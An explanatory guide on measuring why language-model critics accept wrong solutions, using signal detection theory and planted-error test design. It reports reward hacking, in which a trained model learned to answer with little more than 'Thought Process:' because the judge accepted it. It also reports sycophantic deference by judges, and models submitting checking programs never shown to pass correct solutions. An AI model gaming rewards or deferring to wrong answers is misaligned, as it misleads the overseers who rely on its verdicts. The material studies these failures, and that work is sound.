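# How to test why language-model critics accept wrong solutions

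## Why a critic might accept a wrong solution

A critic is a language model asked to judge whether a solution to a problem is correct. It receives the problem and the solution, usually writes out some reasoning, and then gives a verdict. In most uses it has no answer key. The solution comes from a generator, which can be another model, a person, or the same model in an earlier session. Researchers also call critics verifiers, judges, monitors or overseers.

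The simplest use of a critic is filtering. A generator writes many attempts at one problem, and the critic decides which to keep. Suppose 20% of the generator's attempts are correct and the critic accepts 90% of those. If the critic also accepts half of the wrong attempts, only 31% of the attempts it accepts are correct. If it accepts a tenth of the wrong ones, 69% are correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this percentage is the accuracy a system approaches when it keeps drawing new attempts until the critic accepts one.

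In research mathematics, a critic that accepts false results can do lasting damage. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes agents that store every lemma a critic has passed and use them in later proofs, so false lemmas can accumulate and ruin the run. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use a critic to decide which solutions a human expert should review. Their system found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, though Liu adds that the main conclusions still held after revision.

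Critics also review code. A programmer proposes a change (a "pull request"), and the critic comments on any bugs it finds. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) describes a system the company runs on nearly all its own pull requests, though a person still has to approve each change.

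The third use is training, where the critic's score becomes another model's reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on proofs that mathematicians had graded, then used its scores to train a proof writer. False acceptance is especially dangerous here, because training strengthens whatever earns the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, mentions a model that learned to answer with little more than "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted it. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs looked like that.

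### Two errors with many names

A critic can go wrong in two directions. In a false acceptance it calls a wrong solution correct; in a false rejection it calls a correct solution wrong. Each error has its own rate, with its own denominator:

- false-acceptance rate = wrong solutions accepted ÷ all wrong solutions
- false-rejection rate = correct solutions rejected ÷ all correct solutions

Neither the false acceptance rate nor the false rejection rate means much alone. A critic that always answers "correct" never rejects a correct solution, but, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out, it gives every generator a perfect score.

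Whether it is worse to accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one depends on how the critic is used. Trębacz and colleagues let their deployed reviewer miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many, but they want the checks used in training to catch as many mistakes as possible. Nie and colleagues first limit false rejections, because correct solutions to open problems are rare and valuable, then try to reject as many wrong solutions as they can within that limit.

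Differences in terminology make it easy to misread results when comparing papers. A few papers, including *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), use the term "false acceptance". Most use "false positive" or "false negative", and the meaning depends on what they count as a positive. Lu and colleagues, Nie and colleagues, and Gupta and Joshi count a correct solution as positive, so in their papers a false acceptance is a false positive, and the "true negative rate" is one minus the false-acceptance rate.

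In code review, a positive is a reported bug, so the "false positives" that Anthropic writes of filtering out are reports of bugs that don't exist. A false acceptance is then a false negative, which lowers "recall". *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on checking economic theory, and *UDHRBench* (2026), where judges look for human-rights violations, reverse the terms in the same way. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* by using a "correct rejection rate" (one minus the false-acceptance rate) and an "incorrect rejection rate" (the false-rejection rate).

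### Six accounts of one wrong verdict

Suppose a problem asks for the original price of a shirt that costs $80 after a 20% discount. A generator writes that 20% of 80 is 16, that 80 plus 16 is 96, and that the original price was therefore $96. The right answer is $100, because $80 is 80% of the original price. The arithmetic in the wrong solution is correct, but it takes 20% of the sale price instead of the original price. A short check exposes the mistake, since 20% off $96 leaves $76.80, not $80.

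Now suppose that a critic calls the $96 solution correct. There are at least six explanations.

On the inability account, the critic cannot find the error. It confirms both lines of arithmetic but never checks what the percentage applies to, so it finds nothing wrong. Telling it to be stricter would not help much, because it can't tell the $96 solution from the $100 one. Nie and colleagues argue that finding a mistake in a whole solution is harder than confirming one that someone has pointed out, so this critic might well recognize the error at once if told where to look.

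A critic may notice that 20% of 96 is not 16 and still accept the solution. On the lenient-threshold account, it does so because it says "correct" unless the evidence against a solution is overwhelming. Such a critic accepts most doubtful solutions, whether they are right or wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports a similar pattern, which it calls "agreeableness bias", in judges of feedback on students' programs. They recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. Not every critic is lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematical reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong solutions but rejected 39% of correct ones.

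According to the surface-cue account, the critic accepts a wrong solution because of how it is written. The solution sets out its steps neatly and ends "the original price was therefore clearly $96", and the critic treats the polish as evidence that the answer is right. It would have rejected the bare answer "$96". Length may have a similar effect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists, among other judge biases, a preference for longer answers even when they are worse.

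On the authorship account, the critic's verdict depends on who appears to have written the solution. The critic would reject the $96 solution if the prompt attributed it to a pupil, but accept the same text if the prompt attributed it to the critic. This label may be unnecessary if the critic can recognise its own style. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that scores shift when a model is told that an output is its own, though in question answering the shifts are weak and vary between models.

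On the shared-error account, the critic accepts a wrong solution because it would make the same mistake itself. This requires neither a label nor recognition. If asked for the original price, this critic would also have added 20% to $80, so when it works the problem to check the solution, it gets the same $96 and accepts. This can happen to critics that check by solving, which *Variation in Verification* (2025) separates from critics that only inspect the reasoning they receive. A shared error is in one sense a kind of inability, but the shared-error account predicts more specifically that the critic should be worst at catching the mistakes it makes itself.

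A critic shows deference when it can solve the problem itself but accepts a wrong solution anyway. It answers $100 when asked on its own, but when shown the $96 solution, it follows the argument and accepts it. To isolate deference, an experimenter has to start from problems that the model can already solve. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) does this before adding a claim in favour of a wrong answer.

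Several of these explanations can apply to the same critic at once. It might detect the error only weakly, need stronger evidence to reject the solution, and be swayed toward accepting it by the confident last line. It might also fail for different reasons on different problems.

A raw false-acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence about why a critic accepts wrong solutions. Jin and colleagues found that models checking answers to questions about medical images accepted 71% of the wrong ones, and that number alone is consistent with all six accounts. Reading the critic's reasoning doesn't always help either. In a problem from one transcript in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), a girl is paid for mowing the lawn only after the first four times. The critic quotes that condition word for word and then accepts a solution in which she is paid for every mowing.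 The transcript doesn't show whether the critic missed the conflict or saw it and let it go.

A critic may prefer its own wrong answer to a better one because it is guessing on a question it cannot solve, so the rate at which it does this can overstate its favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the critic's own wrong answers with other models' wrong answers and attributed about 90% of the measured self-preference to the critic's uncertainty on such questions.

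### Where the tendency could have come from

The six accounts describe what happens when the critic judges a solution. How the critic came to judge that way is a separate question, though discussions often conflate the two. For example, "The model accepts wrong answers because people trained it to be agreeable" claims both that the critic is deferential or lenient and that people trained it to be agreeable, and either claim could be true without the other.

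A critic's tendency to accept wrong solutions could arise at different stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate good responses to example requests.

Preference training uses comparisons in which people, or models used in their place, choose the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these choices and train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model without a separate reward model, making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

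Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses a test instead of a preference to score solutions. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with a reference or runs the code against tests. In the common method that Gupta and Joshi describe, training makes solutions that score above their group's average more likely. Developers vary the order and mix of these stages, and many models go through more than one round.

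Any of the training stages could produce a critic that accepts the $96 solution. Pretraining text includes people who add the 20% back, so a model might learn the mistake. It also includes many correct worked solutions, so a model might instead learn that written solutions are usually right. Supervised fine-tuning examples might include few blunt rejections. In preference training, raters might have rewarded agreement; *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) cites earlier work that traced sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user, to human preference data. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards a model for reaching $100 but not for checking how someone else reached $96. Shao and colleagues report that models trained this way often declare flawed proofs valid.

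The same cause of false acceptance can arise at different stages of training, and a single stage can contribute to several causes. If false acceptance rose after preference training, that would show that something changed at that stage, but not whether the critic had become more lenient, more deferential or worse at finding errors. Lu and colleagues find that critics tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own, but leave open whether this bias comes from pretraining or later training.

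### What each account predicts

Experiments can distinguish between the accounts because each predicts that different changes will affect the false-acceptance rate. The table shows whether each account, taken alone, predicts a change in the rate when an experimenter alters one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| What the experimenter changes | Inability | Lenient threshold | Surface cue | Authorship | Shared error | Deference |
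|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and length: the same error in more confident or longer prose | No | No | Yes, a rise | No | No | No |
| Authorship: the same text under a different name | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Generator–critic pairing: the critic's own errors in place of another model's, with names hidden | No | No | No | Only if the critic recognises its own text | Yes, a rise | No |
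| Critic capability: a more capable critic on the same solutions | Yes, a fall | No | No | No | Yes, a fall, if it no longer makes the mistake itself | No |
| Training stage: the same model before and after a stage | Only if the stage changed its skill at finding errors | Only if it changed the bar for rejection | Only if it changed the weight given to style | Only if it changed the response to authors | Only if it changed the model's own mistakes | Only if it changed the pull of a shown answer |

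A "no" means that the account does not by itself predict a change, assuming that the manipulation changes only the intended factor, which is hard to ensure. For instance, padding a solution also gives the critic more text to search, so a critic that is bad at finding errors could do worse on long solutions even if it has no bias toward them. Similarly, a more capable critic may also be stricter.

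The last row contains only conditions because the accounts don't cover history. The leniency and deference columns are awkward because their first four rows all contain "no". Detecting leniency requires testing the critic on both correct and wrong solutions, so that an experimenter can distinguish a low bar for acceptance (the threshold) from a poor ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones (sensitivity). Detecting deference requires the critic's unaided answer to the same problem. If the critic answers $100 unaided and then accepts the solution with the answer $96, it was not simply repeating its own mistake.

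## Measuring whether a critic cannot tell or is too willing to accept

Suppose two critics each accept 40% of wrong solutions and reject the other 60%, but the first rejects 2% of correct solutions while the second rejects 40%. The first critic is thirty times as likely to reject a wrong solution as a correct one, so it is clearly detecting errors. The second is only one and a half times as likely to do so, which is not far from guessing at random.

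Telling the 2% critic to be stricter could help a great deal, but telling the 40% critic the same thing would mostly replace wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

Signal detection theory measures this difference. Psychologists first used it to study how people detect faint signals. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses, including lie detection and jury verdicts. In one of its examples, from radiology, doctors classified the same X-ray differently, and it turned out that some needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal.

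### From two rates to two numbers

The theory assumes that every solution gives the critic some amount of evidence of error, measured on a single scale. Wrong solutions score higher on average than correct ones, but the scores overlap because some errors are well hidden and some correct solutions look odd. The critic rejects every solution that scores above its threshold, so its error rates depend on how far apart the two groups' scores are and where the threshold is.

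Treat a wrong solution as the signal and rejection as the response. H is then the share of wrong solutions that the critic rejects (one minus the false-acceptance rate), and F is the share of correct solutions that it rejects (the false-rejection rate). The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: z(p) is the point on a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. The two measures are:

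- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The 2% critic shows where these formulas come from. If the average correct solution is at 0 on an evidence scale measured in standard deviations, the threshold must be at 2.05, because only 2% of correct solutions lie above it. But 60% of wrong solutions lie above it, so the average wrong solution must be 0.25 further up, at about 2.31. The distance between the two averages is d′. The midpoint between them is 1.15, and c is the threshold's distance above that midpoint, 0.90.

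For the 40% critic, the threshold is at 0.25 and the average wrong solution is at 0.51, so d′ is only 0.51. Its c is 0 because the threshold lies at the midpoint. A d′ of 0 would mean the critic could not tell wrong solutions from correct ones at all. A positive c means the critic leans towards accepting, and a negative c means it leans towards rejecting.

With both thresholds at the midpoint, the 2% critic would accept 12% of wrong solutions instead of 40%, and would reject 12% of correct ones. Most of its false acceptances therefore come from a lenient threshold. The 40% critic is already at the midpoint and still accepts 40% of wrong solutions, so its problem is mostly that it cannot tell them from correct ones.

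### Building a test that gives both numbers

Every wrong solution in the test needs a correct twin, which solves the same problem in the same style and at about the same length. The twin of the $96 solution might explain that $80 is 80% of the original price, that 80 divided by 0.8 is 100, and that "the original price was therefore clearly $100". The critic should judge the two in separate sessions so that it can't compare them.

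A test without twins confounds errors with difficulty, because wrong solutions come mostly from hard problems and correct ones from easy problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a critic without an answer key that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A critic like that could get a high d′ on such a test by rejecting whatever looked hard, without finding any errors.

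The labels need checking too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's wrong answers and later found that 16.4% of them were right, because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison with it had failed. On such a set, a perfect critic would appear to wrongly accept 16.4% of the solutions.

Equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions are a sensible default because they give H and F similar precision and keep overall accuracy from being misleading. In *Beyond Consensus*, only about 7.5% of the feedback the judges checked was invalid. On that mix, a judge that recognises 96% of the valid feedback and 25% of the invalid feedback is right about 91% of the time, which is less often than a judge that calls everything valid (92.5%).

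A rate of exactly 0 or 1 breaks the formulas, because z is then infinite. The usual repair is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of solutions in each group, and to do this for every critic, not only for those with extreme rates. But the repaired number depends heavily on the size of the test. Take a critic that rejects 60% of wrong solutions and no correct ones. With 50 solutions of each kind its d′ comes out at about 2.6, and with 500 of each at about 3.3. An estimate like that is best read as "at least this high". (How many pairs a full experiment needs, and how to treat several solutions to one problem, belongs with the combined design later on.)

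A plain "correct" or "incorrect" also leaves out how confident the critic was. With many models, the experimenter can read the probability assigned to each verdict, and a critic can also give a rating. With graded verdicts, the experimenter can try every possible cutoff and plot H against F for each one, which produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that the critic gives a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher score for being wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. An area of 0.5 means the critic is guessing, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that this area measures sensitivity without depending on the critic's threshold. A critic that reasons at length may be almost certain by the time it gives a verdict, which makes its probabilities less informative. The experimenter can then run the critic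 several times on each solution and use the share of runs in which it rejects the solution as the graded score.

The wording of the question can also affect how lenient a critic looks. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a certain tool made sense in a given situation, and most seemed reluctant to act. The researchers then reversed the question (for example, "Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "No" meant acting. In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, nearly all of the apparent reluctance was a preference for the word "No". An experimenter can do the same with critics by asking "Is this solution correct?" in some sessions and "Does this solution contain an error?" in others. A critic biased toward answering "Yes" will look lenient under the first wording and strict under the second. The average of the two c values is a better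 estimate of its real threshold.

Dong and colleagues also give some reason to think that sensitivity and threshold are separate properties of language models, not just two ways of describing the same answers. They nudged the internal activations of four models towards acting, then trained each original model to imitate its nudged version. The models' thresholds moved, but their sensitivity did not change significantly.

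### What d′ and c cannot show

A high c can come from a bias in perception as well as from a lax decision rule. Witt, Taylor and colleagues showed this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (2015), using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which tails at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. Their simulated observers had to tell 5 cm lines from 7 cm lines, and called a line long if it looked longer than 6 cm. The tails changed the apparent length of every line by 13%, while the 6 cm rule stayed the same. This changed c but not d′. When the researchers moved the rule instead and left the apparent lengths alone, they got similar values.

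The same thing can happen with critics. A critic with a d′ of 2.31 and a neutral threshold would reject 88% of wrong solutions and 12% of correct ones when the solutions are plainly written. If rewriting them all in confident prose made each one look sounder by 0.9 standard deviations, the critic would reject 60% of the wrong solutions and 2% of the correct ones. Those are the same rates as the 2% critic's, even though this critic's threshold never moved.

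So a c of 0.90 fits the lenient-threshold and surface-cue accounts equally well. It could also fit the authorship account, if a trusted name makes every solution look better, or the deference account, if merely seeing an answer has the same effect. To tell these accounts apart, an experimenter has to vary the suspected cue and check whether c changes. A study of procedural traces, discussed in the next section, uses d′ and c in this way.

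A critic that relies on a cue can also look as if it cannot tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Witt and colleagues point out that a bias shows up in d′ when it affects only one of the two groups. If the wrong solutions in a test happen to be written more confidently than the correct ones, a critic that trusts confidence will have more trouble telling the two groups apart, and its d′ will fall. This is another reason to give the twins the same style.

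The formulas also assume that the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. Stanislaw and Todorov note that you cannot test this with a single pair of rates, and that the assumption is often doubtful. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it on three small models that answered trivia questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the graded evidence. The widths were unequal in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). That experiment measured models' confidence in their own answers, but unequal widths seem likely for critics too. Wrong solutions range from the absurd to the almost undetectable, so their scores should be more spread out than those of correct solutions.

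This can distort d′ badly. Suppose the evidence from wrong solutions is twice as spread out as the evidence from correct ones, and the two averages are 1.5 apart (measured in standard deviations of the correct group). With a lenient threshold that rejects 2% of correct solutions, the critic rejects 39% of wrong ones, and d′ is 1.78. With a stricter threshold that rejects 40% of correct solutions, it rejects 73% of wrong ones, and d′ is 0.88. Only the threshold has changed, but the critic's measured sensitivity has halved. Comparing the d′ of a very lenient critic with that of a strict one is therefore risky, and the ROC curve is safer.

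Changing the temperature doesn't move the threshold alone either. Cacioli expected it to, but found that higher temperatures also changed the area under the curve, so experimenters should keep the temperature fixed.

Finally, c depends on which errors are in the test, because it measures the distance from the midpoint between the two groups, and that midpoint moves when the errors get easier to spot. If the 2% critic faced errors so blatant that its d′ rose to 4, it would still reject 2% of correct solutions, but its c would fall from 0.90 to 0.05, making it look neutral even though it had become no stricter. Dong and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks, which have no common zero, so a c from one test cannot be compared with a c from another. An experimenter can safely interpret a change in c only between conditions that use the same problems and the same errors.

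### Do critics lean towards accepting?

Most of the language-model judges that researchers have measured do, though some of them lean hard the other way.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had eleven language models grade other models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The judges could see reference answers, so this was an easier job than most critics have. To measure leniency, the researchers used a simpler model than signal detection. With probability P_c, the judge gives the right verdict. Otherwise it guesses, and says "correct" with probability P₊. In the notation used above:

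- P_c = H − F
- P₊ = (1 − H) ÷ (1 − P_c)

An unbiased guesser would have a P₊ of 0.5. Ten of the eleven judges were above that. GPT-4 was at 0.69, and Llama 2 70B was at 0.99, so it marked nearly everything as correct when it was unsure. The exception was JudgeLM 7B, a model built specifically for judging, at 0.19.

For the two critics at the start of this section, the guessing model gives the same diagnosis as signal detection, with P₊ at 0.95 for the 2% critic and 0.50 for the 40% critic. But the guessing model assumes that a critic either knows the right verdict or knows nothing, while signal detection assumes that it always has some evidence, weak or strong. This difference can lead to different conclusions from the same data, and *Beyond Consensus* contains a good example.

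In that study, 14 models judged feedback on 366 student programs, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of the generators. A judge at the edge of the typical range, with the rates of 96% and 25% used above, has a d′ of 1.08 and a c of 1.21, a stronger lean toward accepting than the 2% critic's. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback, which gives it a d′ of 1.07 and a c of 0.45. Under the signal detection model, Gemini was stricter than the first judge but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid. Under the guessing model it was much better, with a P_c of 0.37 against 0.21. If the evidence from invalid feedback is more spread out than the evidence from valid feedback, Gemini's d′ understates its advantage, because a stricter threshold lowers the measured value. Yes-or-no verdicts can't show which of these accounts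 is right, but graded verdicts from the same judges could.

The name "agreeableness bias" is also incomplete, because the judges were not only lenient but also not very good at telling invalid feedback from valid feedback. With a d′ of 1.08, even a perfectly neutral judge would accept about 30% of the invalid feedback and reject about 30% of the valid feedback. All 14 judges missed more than a quarter of the invalid items. A veto rule tested in the study, which counted feedback as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges said so, still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback.

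A judge tuned for overall accuracy should lean towards acceptance when only 7.5% of the items are invalid, so leaning that way is not always a fault.

Gupta and Joshi's survey finds the same tendency to accept in language models that check answers for reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one of these models accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Its c is 0.28, a much weaker bias than in *Beyond Consensus*. The survey's main counterexample is AceMath-7B-RM, the strict mathematical reward model from the previous section, which leans toward rejecting about as strongly as the 2% critic leans toward accepting.

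| Critic | Source | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | d′ | c | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% critic | Worked example | 40% | 2% | 2.31 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 40% critic | Worked example | 40% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Judge at the edge of the typical range | *Beyond Consensus* | 75% | 4% | 1.08 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *Beyond Consensus* | 46.5% | 16.2% | 1.07 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
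| Language model on MATH-500 | Gupta and Joshi | 33.6% | 16.2% | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Gupta and Joshi | 2.0% | 39.2% | 2.33 | −0.89 | 0.59 |

The c values come from different tests, so the rows can be compared only roughly. The AceMath figures come from wrong solutions made by corrupting correct ones, and such errors may be unusually easy to spot. A reward model also produces a score rather than a verdict, so its lean depends on the chosen cutoff. Still, the two clear exceptions, AceMath and JudgeLM, were both trained for evaluation. Gupta and Joshi note that specialised verifiers are more accurate than general models but miss valid variants of an answer. Leniency may be more typical of general-purpose models than of critics in general.

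Gupta and Joshi call the last column J and explain that, when a critic's errors are random, J determines how much useful signal its rewards provide in training. At a J of zero, a model learns nothing from the rewards, and below zero it gets worse. But J is little help in explaining why a critic errs, since the 2% critic and AceMath have nearly the same J and opposite faults. In one experiment that the survey describes, false acceptances also did more harm to training than false rejections at the same J.

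### Why programs that check solutions err the other way

The clearest evidence against a general lean towards acceptance comes from *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Each model received a task, such as fixing a bug or handling a bank customer's request, and had to write a program that would decide whether any given solution was acceptable, rather than read and judge solutions itself. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions to 222 tasks. These included unusual but valid solutions, ordinary mistakes, and deliberate attempts to fool the programs.

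All 19 models wrote programs that were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. The programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong solutions but accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct ones. Those written by GPT-6-astra, the best model overall, rejected 94.6% of wrong solutions and accepted 67.4% of correct ones.

Putting those two rates into the formulas gives a c of −0.58, which misleadingly suggests a critic with a somewhat strict threshold. The average combines broken checks with fairly good ones. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-astra, roughly a third of the programs rejected every solution they received, right or wrong, and those programs accounted for more than 93% of all false rejections. The same could be true of any critic, so it is worth looking at H and F problem by problem before relying on a single c.

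Yin and colleagues looked closely at 16 of the faulty programs. In one task, a bank customer wanted to close a credit card, and the program accepted only solutions that used operations on its list. The list left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. All nine correct solutions used that lookup, so the program rejected them. In another task, the program had to identify three office items in an order, but its list of keywords did not include headphones, so it counted two items and rejected every correct solution.

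These cases suggest how the task can turn a bias toward accepting solutions into a bias toward rejecting them. A critic that reads a solution accepts it unless it finds an error, so a missed error becomes a false acceptance. A checking program usually accepts a solution only if every condition holds. Its author has to foresee every form a correct solution might take, without having seen any of them, and any form the author overlooks becomes a false rejection. Technical failures can also cause false rejections, since a program that runs into an internal error may return "fail".

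The models could have caught many of these mistakes by testing their programs on correct solutions. In eight of the 16 cases, they tested only solutions that fitted their mistaken assumptions. In the other eight, they never got a correct solution to pass and submitted the program anyway. Gupta and Joshi report a similar problem in software repair, where 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference fix.

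Yin and colleagues chose the 16 programs to explain failures, so the cases do not show how common each mistake is. The broader explanation also needs a direct test. An experimenter could give the same model the same solutions twice, once to read and judge and once to check with a program it had written beforehand. If c were positive for reading and negative for the programs, the bias would come from the form of the task rather than a general readiness to say "correct".

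## Planting known errors and varying tone and length

An experimenter can test whether a critic's apparent leniency is really a response to style by rewriting the same solutions in different styles and checking whether c changes. To keep the error the same in every version, the experimenter must know exactly what it is and where it occurs, and the surest way to know is to plant it.

### How to plant an error

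One correct solution to the shirt problem is "The discount was a quarter of the sale price. A quarter of $80 is $20, and 80 + 20 = 100, so the original price was $100." Changing "a quarter" to "a fifth" and carrying the change through gives a wrong solution: "The discount was a fifth of the sale price. A fifth of $80 is $16, and 80 + 16 = 96, so the original price was $96."

One step is wrong, and the later steps follow correctly from it. If the experimenter had left the $20 unchanged, a critic could have caught the mismatch between "a fifth of $80" and "$20" without understanding discounts. If the solution had still ended with $100, its answer would have been right despite the bad reasoning, and a critic that looks only at answers would have had good reason to accept it.

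Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) automated this procedure in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, as part of a study of how well small models can follow and check the reasoning of stronger ones. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro correct solutions by other models and told it to insert exactly one subtle error, such as an arithmetic slip or a wrong sign, that would change the final answer.

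Each edited solution then had to pass three filters. Its length had to stay within 15% of the original, because a critic might otherwise reject wrong solutions just for being longer or shorter. It could not contain giveaway wording such as "incorrect" or "I made a mistake". Its final answer also had to be wrong, because an answer key would mark the solution as correct if the error did not change the answer.

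Matching the length was hard. The share of edited solutions that missed the 15% window was only 3.4% on LSAT (logic questions from the American law school admission test), but 31.8% on MATH (competition problems) and 45.4% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The median change in length doesn't reveal these misses: on GPQA it was an increase of only 0.3%, because about half of the edited solutions grew and half shrank.

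Whether an edit stayed within the length window also depended on which model had written the original solution. On MATH, 98% of the edits to solutions by DeepSeek-R1 stayed within the window, but fewer than half of the edits to solutions by Google's Gemma 3 models did. On GPQA the order reversed, with 41% for DeepSeek-R1 and about three quarters for Gemma 3. A length filter can therefore change the mix of models and problems in a test without anyone noticing. An experimenter should report how many solutions each filter removed for each dataset and model, and should drop a correct solution whenever the wrong one paired with it fails a filter.

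A solution that passes all three filters may still be a flawed test item. A changed answer shows that at least one step is wrong, but there may be other errors, so someone should compare the two texts line by line. Roytburg and colleagues also acknowledge that Gemini's editing may leave traces in the text. If Gemini edits only the wrong solutions, a critic could reject them because they sound edited. To prevent this, Gemini can also make a harmless edit to each correct version, such as changing "80 + 20" to "20 + 80".

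### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors may not closely resemble the errors that generators make on their own. To compare them, Roytburg and colleagues asked three small models whether solutions were fully correct. One set of wrong solutions contained planted errors, and the other contained natural errors from problems that most of the tested generators had failed. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong solutions rejected and the share of correct solutions accepted, so guessing gives 50%.

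| Critic | MATH, planted | MATH, natural | LSAT, planted | LSAT, natural | GPQA, planted | GPQA, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 86.5% | 79.3% | 64.6% | 83.0% | 56.9% | 54.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 85.2% | 70.4% | 65.1% | 81.4% | 54.4% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 50.1% | 55.9% | 58.0% | 52.2% | 52.0% |

For the two better critics, planted errors were easier to catch than natural ones on MATH and much harder on LSAT. On GPQA, all three critics performed close to chance on both kinds of error. So no fixed adjustment can convert a score on planted errors into a score on natural ones.

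Some of the gap probably comes from the problems rather than the errors, because natural errors have no matching correct solutions. A critic that rejects any solution that looks laboured could do well on natural errors. This might explain an odd result on LSAT, where Phi-3-Mini accepted 74% of the planted errors in solutions by Kimi-K2-Thinking but only 5% of that model's natural errors. This is only a guess, but when a model that reasons at length fails on a hard puzzle, its solution may be full of visible hesitation, whereas a planted error sits in an otherwise tidy solution.

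On MATH, the strongest generator's errors show the opposite pattern. Phi-3-Mini accepted 23% of the planted errors in GPT-OSS-120B's solutions and 65% of the natural ones, while OLMo-3-7B accepted 32% and 86%. A strong model's own mistakes may be subtler than the ones Gemini plants, and preference training, which a later section covers, may make them even more convincing.

The kind of checking a planted error requires also matters. Phi-3-Mini could solve only 21% of the MATH problems, yet it was good at catching errors planted in solutions to them. A critic can catch an arithmetic slip by redoing one line, but this won't reveal the shirt error because every line of arithmetic in the $96 solution is right.

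Planted errors are better for comparing conditions because every wrong solution has a correct version to compare it with. The experimenter also knows where the error is and can check whether a critic that rejects the solution identifies the faulty step. But planted errors are weak evidence of how often a critic will fail in use, and they are poorly suited to testing the shared-error account, since an error that Gemini inserted may not be one that the critic would make. Both purposes require natural errors. If confident prose raises false acceptance of planted errors, it is worth repeating the test on a smaller set of natural errors to see whether the effect has the same direction.

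### Which errors critics miss

How often a critic accepts wrong answers depends heavily on how plausible they are. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 1,929 trivia questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers: a plausible one close to the right answer, one on the right topic but clearly wrong, and one from a different subject. Gemma 3 27B then judged each as "the candidate's answer", replying only yes or no.

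| Wrong answer | False acceptance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 31% | 2.57 | 0.78 |
| Clearly wrong, right topic | 11% | 3.07 | 0.33 |
| Unrelated | 2% | 5.08 | 0.14 |

(The authors define c with the opposite sign, so the table reverses it.)

The same model, with the same prompt, looks like a mediocre critic or a nearly perfect one depending on which wrong answers it judges. In the shirt problem, $96 would be a plausible wrong answer, while $60 would be much easier to reject because it would mean the discount raised the price.

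The model that Kumaran and colleagues tested accepted at least 97% of correct answers in every condition, so its threshold for acceptance, measured from the correct answers, hardly moved. They conclude from the falling c that the model's bias towards "yes" fades when the answer is plainly wrong, but a simpler reading is that the midpoint between correct and wrong answers moved, as it did when the 2% critic faced blatant errors. The false-acceptance rates are more reliable than the d′ values, because d′ also requires a rate for correct answers, and few if any of the answers that GPT-4o wrote to be wrong turned out to be right.

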